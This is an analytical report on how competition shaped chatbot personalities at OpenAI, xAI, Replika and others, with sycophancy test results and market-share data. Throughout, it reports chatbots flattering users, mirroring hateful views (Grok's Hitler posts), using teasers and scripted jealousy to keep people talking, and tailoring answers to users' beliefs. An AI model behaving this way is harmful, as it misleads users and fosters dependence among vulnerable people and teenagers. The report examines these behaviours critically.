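OpenAI's safety reasons for the change included the April update, the strange emails from users, and the results of a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. A new, more humanlike voice had prompted the study, but the voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone, because lonely people may use it more. The finding was still awkward for OpenAI, which measured success partly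 by how often people came back.

Rivalry doesn't explain well why GPT-5 is less flattering. The A/B tests in April had shown that users returned more often to a flattering model, so a company concerned only with market share would probably have kept some of the flattery. But OpenAI may have expected that GPT-5's greater capability would make up for the lost flattery.

Outside testers found GPT-5 safer. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested it with psychiatrists at Stanford and found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o. An MIT lab found that it also responded significantly better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

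Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. According to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, but within days Altman promised to keep it for paying customers. OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 itself warmer. Fla, in *OpenAI updates GPT-5 for warmer, more approachable chat responses*, reports that the changes include phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", and that internal tests found no increase in flattery. That is a little hard to believe, because a chatbot that praises the start of a bad cover letter is flattering the applicant. OpenAI's tests may have measured something narrower, such as agreement with mistaken opinions.

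OpenAI made both changes quickly after users complained, and it gave the complaints as its reason. Rivals probably mattered indirectly, since a company has more reason to act on a complaint when the customer can leave. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, which is weak evidence that it feared losing them. Even a tiny rise in cancellations is expensive when customers pay a flat monthly fee, but running an old model for everyone would have cost money too.

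### Code Orange

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise distress and calm conversations down, with guidance from mental health experts, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In a supplement to GPT-5's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, OpenAI introduced a test of whether ChatGPT encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence. The company also examined a sample of conversations and found signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people at the time. Later that month it added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them rely on the assistant emotionally.

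That same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message that four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

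This is some of the strongest evidence that competition rewards habit-forming talk. The head of the product linked rivals, the safer model's lack of appeal and a target for daily use. But the reported message contained no instruction to flatter users, and OpenAI could also have pursued the target with faster answers or better search.

Altman gave a different reason in public. In mid-October he wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. This is compatible with Turley's explanation of why the company was in a hurry to have a warmer chatbot, since Altman was explaining why OpenAI thought one was now acceptable.

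GPT-5.1 followed on November 12. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted it to be "more enjoyable to talk to". ChatGPT already had optional personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and OpenAI added Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. The controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji came in December.

OpenAI said it had considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and its successor, GPT-5.2. Code Orange may have added urgency, but OpenAI had begun making GPT-5 warmer in August, before Turley's message. The company was under pressure from both user complaints and rivals to make the model friendlier, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed to GPT-5.1.

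The personality settings let OpenAI address opposite complaints at once. Users who found GPT-5 cold could select Friendly, and those tired of enthusiasm could select Efficient. The settings do less for safety, because the people most likely to become dependent on a friendly chatbot may also be the most likely to choose one.

### Code red

Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on Arena's leaderboard. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) described a memo in which he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT ahead of other projects, such as agents. According to Bloomberg, Altman didn't specify which fixes should come first.

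Google clearly caused OpenAI's code red, but whether the code red changed ChatGPT's manner is much less clear. GPT-5.1 had already been out for nearly three weeks when OpenAI declared the code red, so it can't explain that model's manner. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, the everyday version of the model, to make it more conversational. Nineteen days later it updated the same model to be more measured and grounded.

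The pressure claim predicts the January change, but the February change is roughly the opposite. OpenAI may have overshot and corrected itself, or users may have preferred the calmer version, in which case competition would have rewarded restraint. OpenAI described both updates as improvements and published no test results that would distinguish these possibilities.

### Who still wanted GPT-4o?

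On February 13, 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which might suggest that few people wanted its warm and flattering manner.

The figure shows less than that, because most users couldn't choose GPT-4o. Since August it had been available only to people who paid. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan. Then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice:

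0.1% / 5% = 2%

Even those people had to choose an older model over the default every day to be counted. Others may have settled for GPT-5.1's friendlier personality or cancelled their subscriptions after the August launch. But some of the remaining users may have kept GPT-4o out of habit or because they liked its writing. So the figure is decent evidence that few subscribers were loyal to GPT-4o, but poor evidence about how many people want a warm chatbot.

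GPT-4o's 0.1% share of daily users also represents a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculates about 100,000, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. That assumption is probably low, because ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users a few months earlier. If half of them opened it on a given day, GPT-4o would have had 400,000 daily users.

The users who wanted to keep GPT-4o were unusually determined. Thousands of messages about it arrived while Altman was a guest on a live podcast. Some users tried to build their own versions by training other models on GPT-4o's answers, which software developers could still access. Many objected that GPT-5.2 had extra safeguards against the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some might grieve for the model as they would for a friend.

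OpenAI went ahead anyway, less than three months after the code red. This suggests that competition doesn't always force companies to give attached users whatever they want. Even a loud, devoted group can be too small to influence a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

OpenAI said it retired the model because few people used it, but it had other reasons too. By late November 2025 it was facing five wrongful death lawsuits, and keeping a model with a known sycophancy problem could have added to its legal risk. Maintaining an old model also takes staff and computing power. How much each reason mattered isn't known. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, four months after releasing it, so people who had switched to it for its warmth had to move again.

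### Smaller changes in 2026

OpenAI made frequent but smaller changes to ChatGPT's manner during the rest of the year. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* covered the release of GPT-5.5 Instant in May. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, described the model's June update, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 in August. The other entries in this table come from OpenAI's release notes.

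| Date | Change in manner | OpenAI's stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases | Acting on users' feedback |
| March 16 | Fewer teasers at the end of answers | A better follow-up tone |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant: fewer emoji and unnecessary follow-up questions | More useful and enjoyable conversations |
| May 28 | Fewer long or bullet-heavy answers | Better style and quality |
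| Late June | Better at grasping the purpose of a question and adapting to objections | "More fun to talk to" |
| August 6 | GPT-5.6: less unnecessary formatting, detail suited to the question | More focused answers |

Only the first entry attributes a change to users' feedback, and none mentions a rival. That omission is weak evidence that rivals didn't matter, because companies rarely announce that they have changed a product to keep customers.

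The March 16 update is the most relevant to habit-forming talk. In it, OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's use of teasers like "You'll never believe…", which websites have long used to get clicks. OpenAI's note doesn't explain how ChatGPT acquired the habit. It may have come from training on users' reactions, since a good teaser gets users to send another message. In May, OpenAI also reduced unnecessary follow-up questions.

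Competition may have encouraged this, because teasers are easy to recognise and quickly become irritating. A chatbot's bias towards the user's side in a quarrel is harder to notice, so a company could remove the teasers under pressure from users and still have little commercial reason to fix the bias.

OpenAI meant GPT-5.5 Instant to be more personal as well as tidier. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), it promised "a more natural conversational tone" and better use of what people had already told the model. For paying users on the web, the model could initially draw on past chats, uploaded files and a connected Gmail account. Axios suggested that the changes might make people rely on ChatGPT more. That could happen even if the tone stayed the same, because a chatbot that remembers a job applicant's work history saves them from explaining it again.

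According to Gangwar, the June update made GPT-5.5 Instant better at adapting when a user objected to an answer, instead of repeating its earlier approach. That is useful when the user is right, but if a job applicant wrongly insists that an employer's name has only one "n", the chatbot should keep its answer. A fair test would count how often the model changes its answer after correct objections and after mistaken ones. Without those two numbers, the "more fun" update could have made the chatbot more responsive to valid objections or more sycophantic. Gangwar thought the improvements might help OpenAI keep its customers, which is plausible but is a journalist's inference, not a reported motive.

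With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also removed the limit on text messages for free users. This could easily have increased the time people spent with ChatGPT and the number of adverts they saw, even though the new model's answers were meant to be more focused.

### GPT-6 and features that bring people back

OpenAI launched GPT-6 in ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, and presented it mainly as a change of format. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, it can combine text with diagrams, calculators and games, and it can start answering before it has finished thinking. The announcement doesn't describe a new tone. OpenAI removed most style rules from that month's Model Spec, but that isn't evidence that GPT-6 became warmer or colder.

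Other products released that autumn gave people new reasons to return. OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, and in late October it began letting them text some American subscribers without waiting for a message. Some people could play Snake while ChatGPT generated an image. A text about a delayed flight is useful, and it also brings the user back. A company may be able to gain daily users without making its chatbot more flattering, and studies that examine only the wording of answers would miss these methods.

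### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI restricted friend-like talk most in ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features for accounts that it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. It launched on August 18, 2026. The Model Spec now barred ChatGPT from suggesting to a teenager that it had feelings for them or was conscious. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that staff had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model.

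Safety is the best explanation here. The launch followed teen suicides and other worries about young people's use of chatbots, and a less companionable chatbot seems unlikely to win teenagers from a rival. But parents have a say in what their children use, so a reputation for safety has some commercial value.

OpenAI began publishing test results for under-18s in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August models. The card described difficult examples involving self-harm, eating disorders, age-restricted goods, graphic violence and sexual content. A separate test, with no stated focus on teenagers, included emotional reliance. In that test, a simulated user pressures the model over a long conversation, and OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply with its policies.

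GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users, did about as well on emotional reliance as the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, but significantly worse on self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that undesirable replies on these subjects had not increased when it tried the model on real users. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a live experiment than to a warning from another kind of test. This time the experiment at least measured bad replies rather than what people liked, and OpenAI promised to investigate why the results differed.

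OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the October models, again has one section on users under 18 and another on simulated mental health conversations. Tests like these measure how well a model follows OpenAI's rules in conversations chosen to be hard, but they don't measure how many teenagers become attached to ChatGPT in ordinary use.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, tested the teen version of ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* concluded that, despite the new rules, ChatGPT "still talks like a friend when teens treat it like a person". The chatbot also failed to refer teenagers for help with mental health problems in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. The Institute rated the teen version an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

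Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, reports that the teen version had largely stopped asking follow-up questions that keep a conversation going, but still used other language that invited teenagers to stay, even in a crisis. OpenAI replied that the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work.

The Institute called the launch a natural experiment because it had used the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts before and after. But it ran the first round in July and early August, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 on August 6, so some of the differences between the rounds may come from the new model instead of the teen settings. This doesn't weaken the finding that ChatGPT still talked like a friend after the launch. The Institute published its results on the day GPT-6 arrived, so they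 apply to the earlier model. It also found that some teenagers may never get the new rules, because accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged their age.

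## Why have some companies offered edgy or companion personas?

OpenAI has to keep ChatGPT acceptable to more than a billion people, so it has mostly made small changes to the chatbot's personality. A smaller company can risk putting some people off. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made its chatbot Grok irreverent on purpose, and apps such as Replika sell a chatbot as a friend or lover. These personas make the market more varied, but they can still flatter people or keep them talking.

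### Grok's rebellious streak

xAI released Grok in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) described a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions" most others rejected, and advised people who hated humour not to use it. The model itself was respectable but not the best. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 73% and GPT-4 scored 86%. A company that can't yet offer the best answers has an obvious reason to offer different ones.

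Musk also had a political reason. He wanted Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking", unlike rivals he called "woke", according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin.

On July 7, 2025, xAI updated the Grok account that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. The account then praised Adolf Hitler and complained about the number of Jews in Hollywood, as described in The Brussels Times' *Elon Musk's AI company apologises for 'Hitler' messages sent by Grok model*. xAI apologised and said that the update had accidentally restored some old instructions, which were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

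Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation, in which the company blamed three of these instructions. One was to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct. Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. The third was to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said it had identified them through experiments that included removing parts of the instructions. It concluded that Grok had expressed unethical opinions to engage users, and had reinforced any leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech.

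If that is right, much of Grok's edginess was sycophancy, because it was agreeing with its users while offending people outside the conversation. During the GPT-4o episode, ChatGPT reportedly had a similar instruction to match the user's vibe, and it gushed over users. A chatbot that mirrors people may be sweet or hateful depending on who is using it.

The instructions probably weren't the whole cause. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses, but also that Grok was trained partly on posts from X. If Claude and Gemini were given the same three instructions and neither praised Hitler, that would suggest Grok's training was partly responsible. Grok had also posted propaganda about a "white genocide" in South Africa two months before the July update, as The New Arab noted, so the update wasn't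 its only problem.

### A girlfriend with instructions

Within a week of the Hitler posts, xAI launched two animated companions for paying users. *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend* (Desmarais, 2025) describes one, Ani, who responded to explicit commands. The other was Bad Rudy, a foul-mouthed red panda. According to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, xAI designed both to change as the subscriber built a "relationship" with them.

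The Washington Post obtained the instructions xAI had written for its companions. Ani had to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and be extremely jealous. Another companion had to leave users "breathless and wanting more right now", and another had to add a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. xAI had explicitly instructed the chatbot to keep people talking, whereas OpenAI's overeager version of GPT-4o had emerged from training on users' reactions. Two people also told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk promoted a new metric in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent in conversation with Grok.

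Common Sense Media (2026) found that, besides conversation, the companions had relationship levels, "streaks" that unlocked special clothing, and push notifications that continued sexual scenarios. Mobile games have long used levels and streaks, which can bring people back even to a character they don't much enjoy talking to. The time people spend with a companion is therefore weak evidence of how appealing its personality is, unless the product has none of these features.

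### Grok 4.1 and the price of charm

In November 2025, xAI also trained its main model for personality. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) says the company used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style and calls the result "compelling to speak with". xAI quietly tested Grok 4.1 on users for two weeks before the launch. In blind comparisons, users preferred it to its predecessor about 65% of the time, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok 4.1 has arrived*.

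On launch day, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported that sycophancy had risen from 7% in Grok 4 to 19% in the version that reasons before answering and 23% in the faster version that doesn't. The test measures how often the model accepts a misleading hint added to a question. For example, the user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and suggests nitrogen, when the answer is hydrogen.

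In the same document, xAI wrote that its training to reduce sycophancy had worked. Both statements can be true if optimising for personality raised sycophancy by more than the other training lowered it. As with GPT-4o, users preferred a more sycophantic model, though they may have had better reasons, because Grok 4.1 was also faster and made fewer things up.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, includes two more tests:

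| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer after a misleading hint | 7% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
| Validated a user's persistent delusion | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Gave substantially different answers to users with opposite beliefs | 36% | not reported | 35–38% |

Grok 4.1 did worst on both the delusion test and the test with misleading hints, so its bad result with the hints is less likely to have been a quirk of that test. The later improvement took five months, and xAI credited it to better training against sycophancy.

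Grok's result on the last test hardly changed. For this test, xAI takes a real user question, for example about UFO sightings, and makes two versions, one from a user who believes in aliens and one from a user who doesn't. More than a third of the time, Grok gave the two users substantially different answers. Some of those differences may be harmless changes of emphasis. Still, Grok had become much better at rejecting bad chemistry but continued to adapt its answers to the user's beliefs, which fits poorly with its marketing as a fearless truth-teller.

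### From girlfriend to colleague

Grok grew quickly while it had these personas. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia that Grok's share of daily US chatbot-app users rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later. Downloads roughly doubled in early January 2026, when news broke that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. But its share had already reached 12% in December, so most of the growth came before that news.

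About 82% of Grok's weekly users were men, compared with half of ChatGPT's. Grok's anime girlfriend persona, Ani, may not explain the difference, since Claude has no such persona and 78% of its users were men.

Grok's downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that in mid-January xAI had blocked the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing. The restriction may have driven people away, or the publicity may have worn off. In a survey of more than 260,000 Americans who use AI, only 0.174%, or roughly 450 people, said they paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026.

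Gruber (2026) quotes a report in The Information in which two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic was pornographic images and videos, adult role-play or similar material. Traffic doesn't measure the number of users, since someone who generates 200 images in an evening adds far more to it than someone who asks about the weather. Herald Business reports that people inside the company objected to this reliance on adult content.

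By the summer, the company was presenting Grok differently. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company was pitching July's Grok 4.5 more for coding and office tasks than as a consumer chatbot. The company, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXSI, launched Grok Bot, which SpaceXSI (2026) described as "an AI teammate you can give real work to". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* is largely about coding and office work. It reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04%, but this comes from a new internal test and can't be compared with the earlier figures.

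In October, Musk said that Grok Bot would also use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Claude may now do some of the work for people who choose Grok for its rebellious streak.

### Replika, Character.AI and Meta's characters

Grok is a general assistant that also offers companions, but Replika's main product is the companion. Users create a chatbot friend and talk to it over months or years. In 2020 the app ran on OpenAI's technology. Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many people fell in love with their Replikas and that sexual conversations were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

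OpenAI's staff argued about whether to keep supplying the app. Some thought it was too risky, while others thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users reacted as if a partner had died or come back as a stranger. Within two months the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School later studied the episode and found that users who felt their companion's identity had ended were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version.

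Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have created, including fictional heroes and imaginary therapists. It has reported about 20 million monthly users, and in its early days it said that active users spent around two hours a day on the service. That average excludes people who tried it once and left, but it is still far more time than a task like editing a cover letter takes. In November 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from regulators, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. This meant giving up some usage, which a company that cared only about engagement would not have done voluntarily.

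In September 2023, Meta instead introduced characters with celebrities' faces, including a Dungeon Master who looked like Snoop Dogg. It dropped them in less than a year and encouraged people to make their own. Their removal caused nothing like the grief over Replika, probably because people become attached to a character through the history they share with it, which a famous face can't supply. This would explain why withdrawing a companion is much harder than launching one, and why a company might keep a persona it has come to regret.

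### OpenAI's erotic mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The announcement came three months after Ani's launch and in the same month as OpenAI's "Code Orange" about competition. The timing suggests that competition was a motive, but OpenAI's staff had been having the same argument about adults' freedom since Replika.

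Microsoft publicly refused to follow. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said that month that Microsoft would not provide simulated erotica, though other companies would. Microsoft still presented Copilot as friendly. It had called Copilot a companion since 2023, and that same October it gave Copilot an animated face named Mico. Refusing to provide erotica also lost Microsoft little business, because it sells much of its software to employers, who are unlikely to want an erotic Copilot.

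OpenAI postponed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). One adviser had warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

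Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) also connects the decision to growing competition from Anthropic and Google, which led OpenAI to concentrate on its core products. In this case, competition seems to have discouraged a companion persona. Anthropic and Google were threatening OpenAI with better tools for work, and a companion persona would not have helped it catch up. If Replika or xAI had been the main threat, OpenAI might have decided differently.

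### Does edginess spread?

In August 2026, ChatGPT used the f-word to describe an anime character's behaviour while chatting with a journalist. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reports that the journalist's colleagues had noticed the same thing, as had people in two Reddit threads. Nobody seems to have counted how often it happened, and people are more likely to notice an unexpected swear word than a polite answer.

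GPT-5.6 had become ChatGPT's everyday model two weeks earlier, and OpenAI lets its models adapt to a user's tone. The journalist had written "God damn" but hadn't sworn as strongly as ChatGPT. The most likely explanation is that the new model reacted more strongly to hints like this than the old one did. The launch of ChatGPT for Teens that same week may also have made OpenAI less worried about what adults would see, but there is no direct evidence for this. Someone could test the first explanation by sending both models the same mildly rude conversations and counting the swear words in their replies.

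Neither explanation depends on Grok. An optional personality would be a safer way for OpenAI to attract people who like Grok's manner, and OpenAI already had one called Cynic. Options like this make edginess less useful to a smaller rival as long-term protection against competition, and make it less likely to become a big assistant's default manner.

### A niche, an owner's taste or unmet demand?

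The search for a niche explains Grok's launch fairly well. xAI entered the market late, its model was weaker than GPT-4, and Grok long ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings. Economic models of positioning suggest that a newcomer in this situation may do better by setting itself apart from the leader, especially if it charges for its product. xAI's later shift towards office work also fits this explanation, since by then xAI had other ways to compete. But a company can find a niche without making its chatbot rude. Anthropic also needed to stand out from OpenAI, and it chose to promote a calm chatbot without adverts.

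Musk's taste explains the choice better. xAI modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, one of his favourite books, according to The Conversation. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and was in a custody dispute with him, told the Washington Post that he had often shown her messages asking engineers to make Grok more "based", internet slang for being unafraid to offend. She is hardly neutral, but the Wall Street Journal also reported that Musk was heavily invested in Ani's design, according to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*. For a while, Grok also praised Musk as smarter than Einstein and fitter than LeBron James (Novak, 2026, *I Want Everything Completely Uncensored*). Probably few customers wanted that, though it may have been an accident of training.

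Unmet demand is the best explanation for companions. Replika and Character.AI found large audiences without Musk, and OpenAI, despite its size, was prepared to enter the market. Novak obtained complaints about Grok that customers had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission. Some customers were angry that Grok was more censored than they had expected, and one mentioned "a mass cancellation". People who complain to a regulator aren't typical customers, and the claim of a mass cancellation comes from one person. Together with the traffic estimates, though, the complaints suggest that many people came to Grok for sexual material that the large assistants refused to produce. There is much less evidence that they came for its jokes or its politics.

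OpenAI retreated from offering an erotic ChatGPT, which would have been a good test of why people used Grok and why xAI offered Ani. If Grok's users had switched to it, that would have been strong evidence that they wanted the erotic content rather than Grok itself. xAI would probably have tried something new if it was looking for a niche, but would have kept Ani whatever happened to its market share if it was following its owner's taste.

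xAI could still run a cleaner experiment by giving new subscribers either a plain Grok or a rebellious one at random and comparing how many were still paying after six months. If the plain version did better and xAI kept the rebellious one anyway, Musk's taste would be the obvious explanation. Internal messages would also help, because they could show whether changes to Grok's instructions followed usage figures or requests from Musk. Some may become public through lawsuits such as New Mexico's case against Musk and his companies over sexual images of children, which, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), accuses them of ignoring warnings from staff.

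## Do people switch chatbots because of personality?

The best evidence would come from a company that changed only its chatbot's tone, keeping the same model, price, usage limits and place on people's phones, and counted how many users left. OpenAI came close in January 2026 when it gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational system prompt. OpenAI can compare daily use before and after the change, but outsiders mostly have monthly traffic estimates. Fortune (2026) reported that visits to ChatGPT's website recovered that January after falling for two months. But the new prompt was live for only the last ten days of the month, and many people were returning to work or school after the holidays.

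Market shares are even harder to interpret, because a company usually changes its chatbot's manner and abilities together, and its share also depends on what its rivals do.

### What the market shares measure

The analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT's share of the market had fallen below 50% for the first time in March. This share is based on the number of people who use each assistant's app or website. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* gives the shares for May. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) instead counts visits to seven chatbots' websites. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) counts both website visits and app sessions for six chatbots.

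| What is counted | Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using the app or website | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website visits | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Website visits and app sessions | September 2026 | 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

ChatGPT has less than half of the market or more than four-fifths, depending on the measure. It had about 61 billion sessions in September but only about six billion website visits, so roughly nine in ten sessions must have been in the app.

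A company's share of users can also fall without anybody leaving. Suppose ten people use only ChatGPT, and then four of them start using Gemini as well. ChatGPT still has all ten users, but its share drops from 100% to 71% because it now has ten of the 14 user accounts in the market. Sensor Tower seems to calculate shares this way, counting a person who uses two assistants once for each.

Much the same happened to website visits. Visits to ChatGPT fell 2%, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later, while visits to all seven chatbots rose from 8.43 billion to 10.68 billion. ChatGPT's share fell by 16.5 percentage points, but it would have dropped from 73% to 58% even if ChatGPT had kept all its visits. Some of the rivals' new visits might have gone to ChatGPT if the rivals hadn't existed, but the figures don't show large numbers of people leaving ChatGPT.

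Other measures also show a growing market. Sensor Tower projected that people would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. OECD.AI's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates that the share of people using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on the web rose from 18% to 28% during 2025, on average across the countries studied. ChatGPT's share of website visits has also partly recovered, from a low of 53.7% in May 2026 to above 57% by September, when OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

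Changes in measurement can also shift usage figures more than a change in a chatbot's tone plausibly would. When Microsoft moved Copilot to a new web address, visits to the old one fell by 52% in October, although the total for both addresses hardly changed. Statcounter, another analytics company, reported that ChatGPT's share fell from 80% to 52% in one month. Momentic thinks Statcounter counts how often chatbots send people to other websites, rather than how often people use chatbots.

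### Other reasons people moved

Gemini took most of the share that ChatGPT lost. It grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, after Google released its Nano Banana image generator in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025). People who tried Gemini to edit photos weren't necessarily unhappy with ChatGPT's personality.

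Google can also show Gemini to people who weren't looking for it. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes much of Gemini's growth to Google's search engine, Android phone system and office software. Differences between countries suggest how much factors like these can matter. In September 2026, Gemini had 45% of website visits in Italy but only 12.5% in Australia, by Momentic's count. Any difference in how Gemini comes across in Italian is surely too small to explain a gap that large.

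OpenAI also spent about nine times as much on US advertising in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier, and Anthropic spent nearly 13 times as much, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026).

The clearest case of people leaving ChatGPT over a single event was political. In early 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War, while Anthropic declined to partner with it. In the week of March 9–15, people in the US uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate. Many seemed to move to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. Some people who uninstalled the app may have kept using the website, and uninstalls later fell back towards normal. Still, the episode shows that many people can switch chatbots within days when they care about the reason.

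TechRadar concludes from Sensor Tower's data that people switch chatbots because of new models, links with other products, prices and company politics. It doesn't list tone, but usage data alone can't show why people switch.

### What happened after ChatGPT's tone changed?

ChatGPT's personality has changed abruptly several times, so someone could check what happened to its traffic after each change. The figures below come from Momentic, except for the decline in late 2025, which Fortune reported.

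| Change | Website visits afterwards | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, August 2025 | ChatGPT kept 78–79% of visits through August, and its visits peaked in October | OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for subscribers |
| Warmer GPT-5.1, November 12, 2025 | ChatGPT's visits fell in November and December | Google's Gemini 3, holidays |
| OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, February 13, 2026 | Claude's visits rose 111% from February to March | The Department of War agreement |

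The first two rows are roughly the opposite of what we would expect if people left cold chatbots for warm ones. ChatGPT had its busiest month on the web two months after users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and its traffic fell after OpenAI made it friendlier with GPT-5.1. This makes it hard to argue that tone was the main influence on traffic. Gemini 3 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1, so the fall doesn't show that warmth drives people away.

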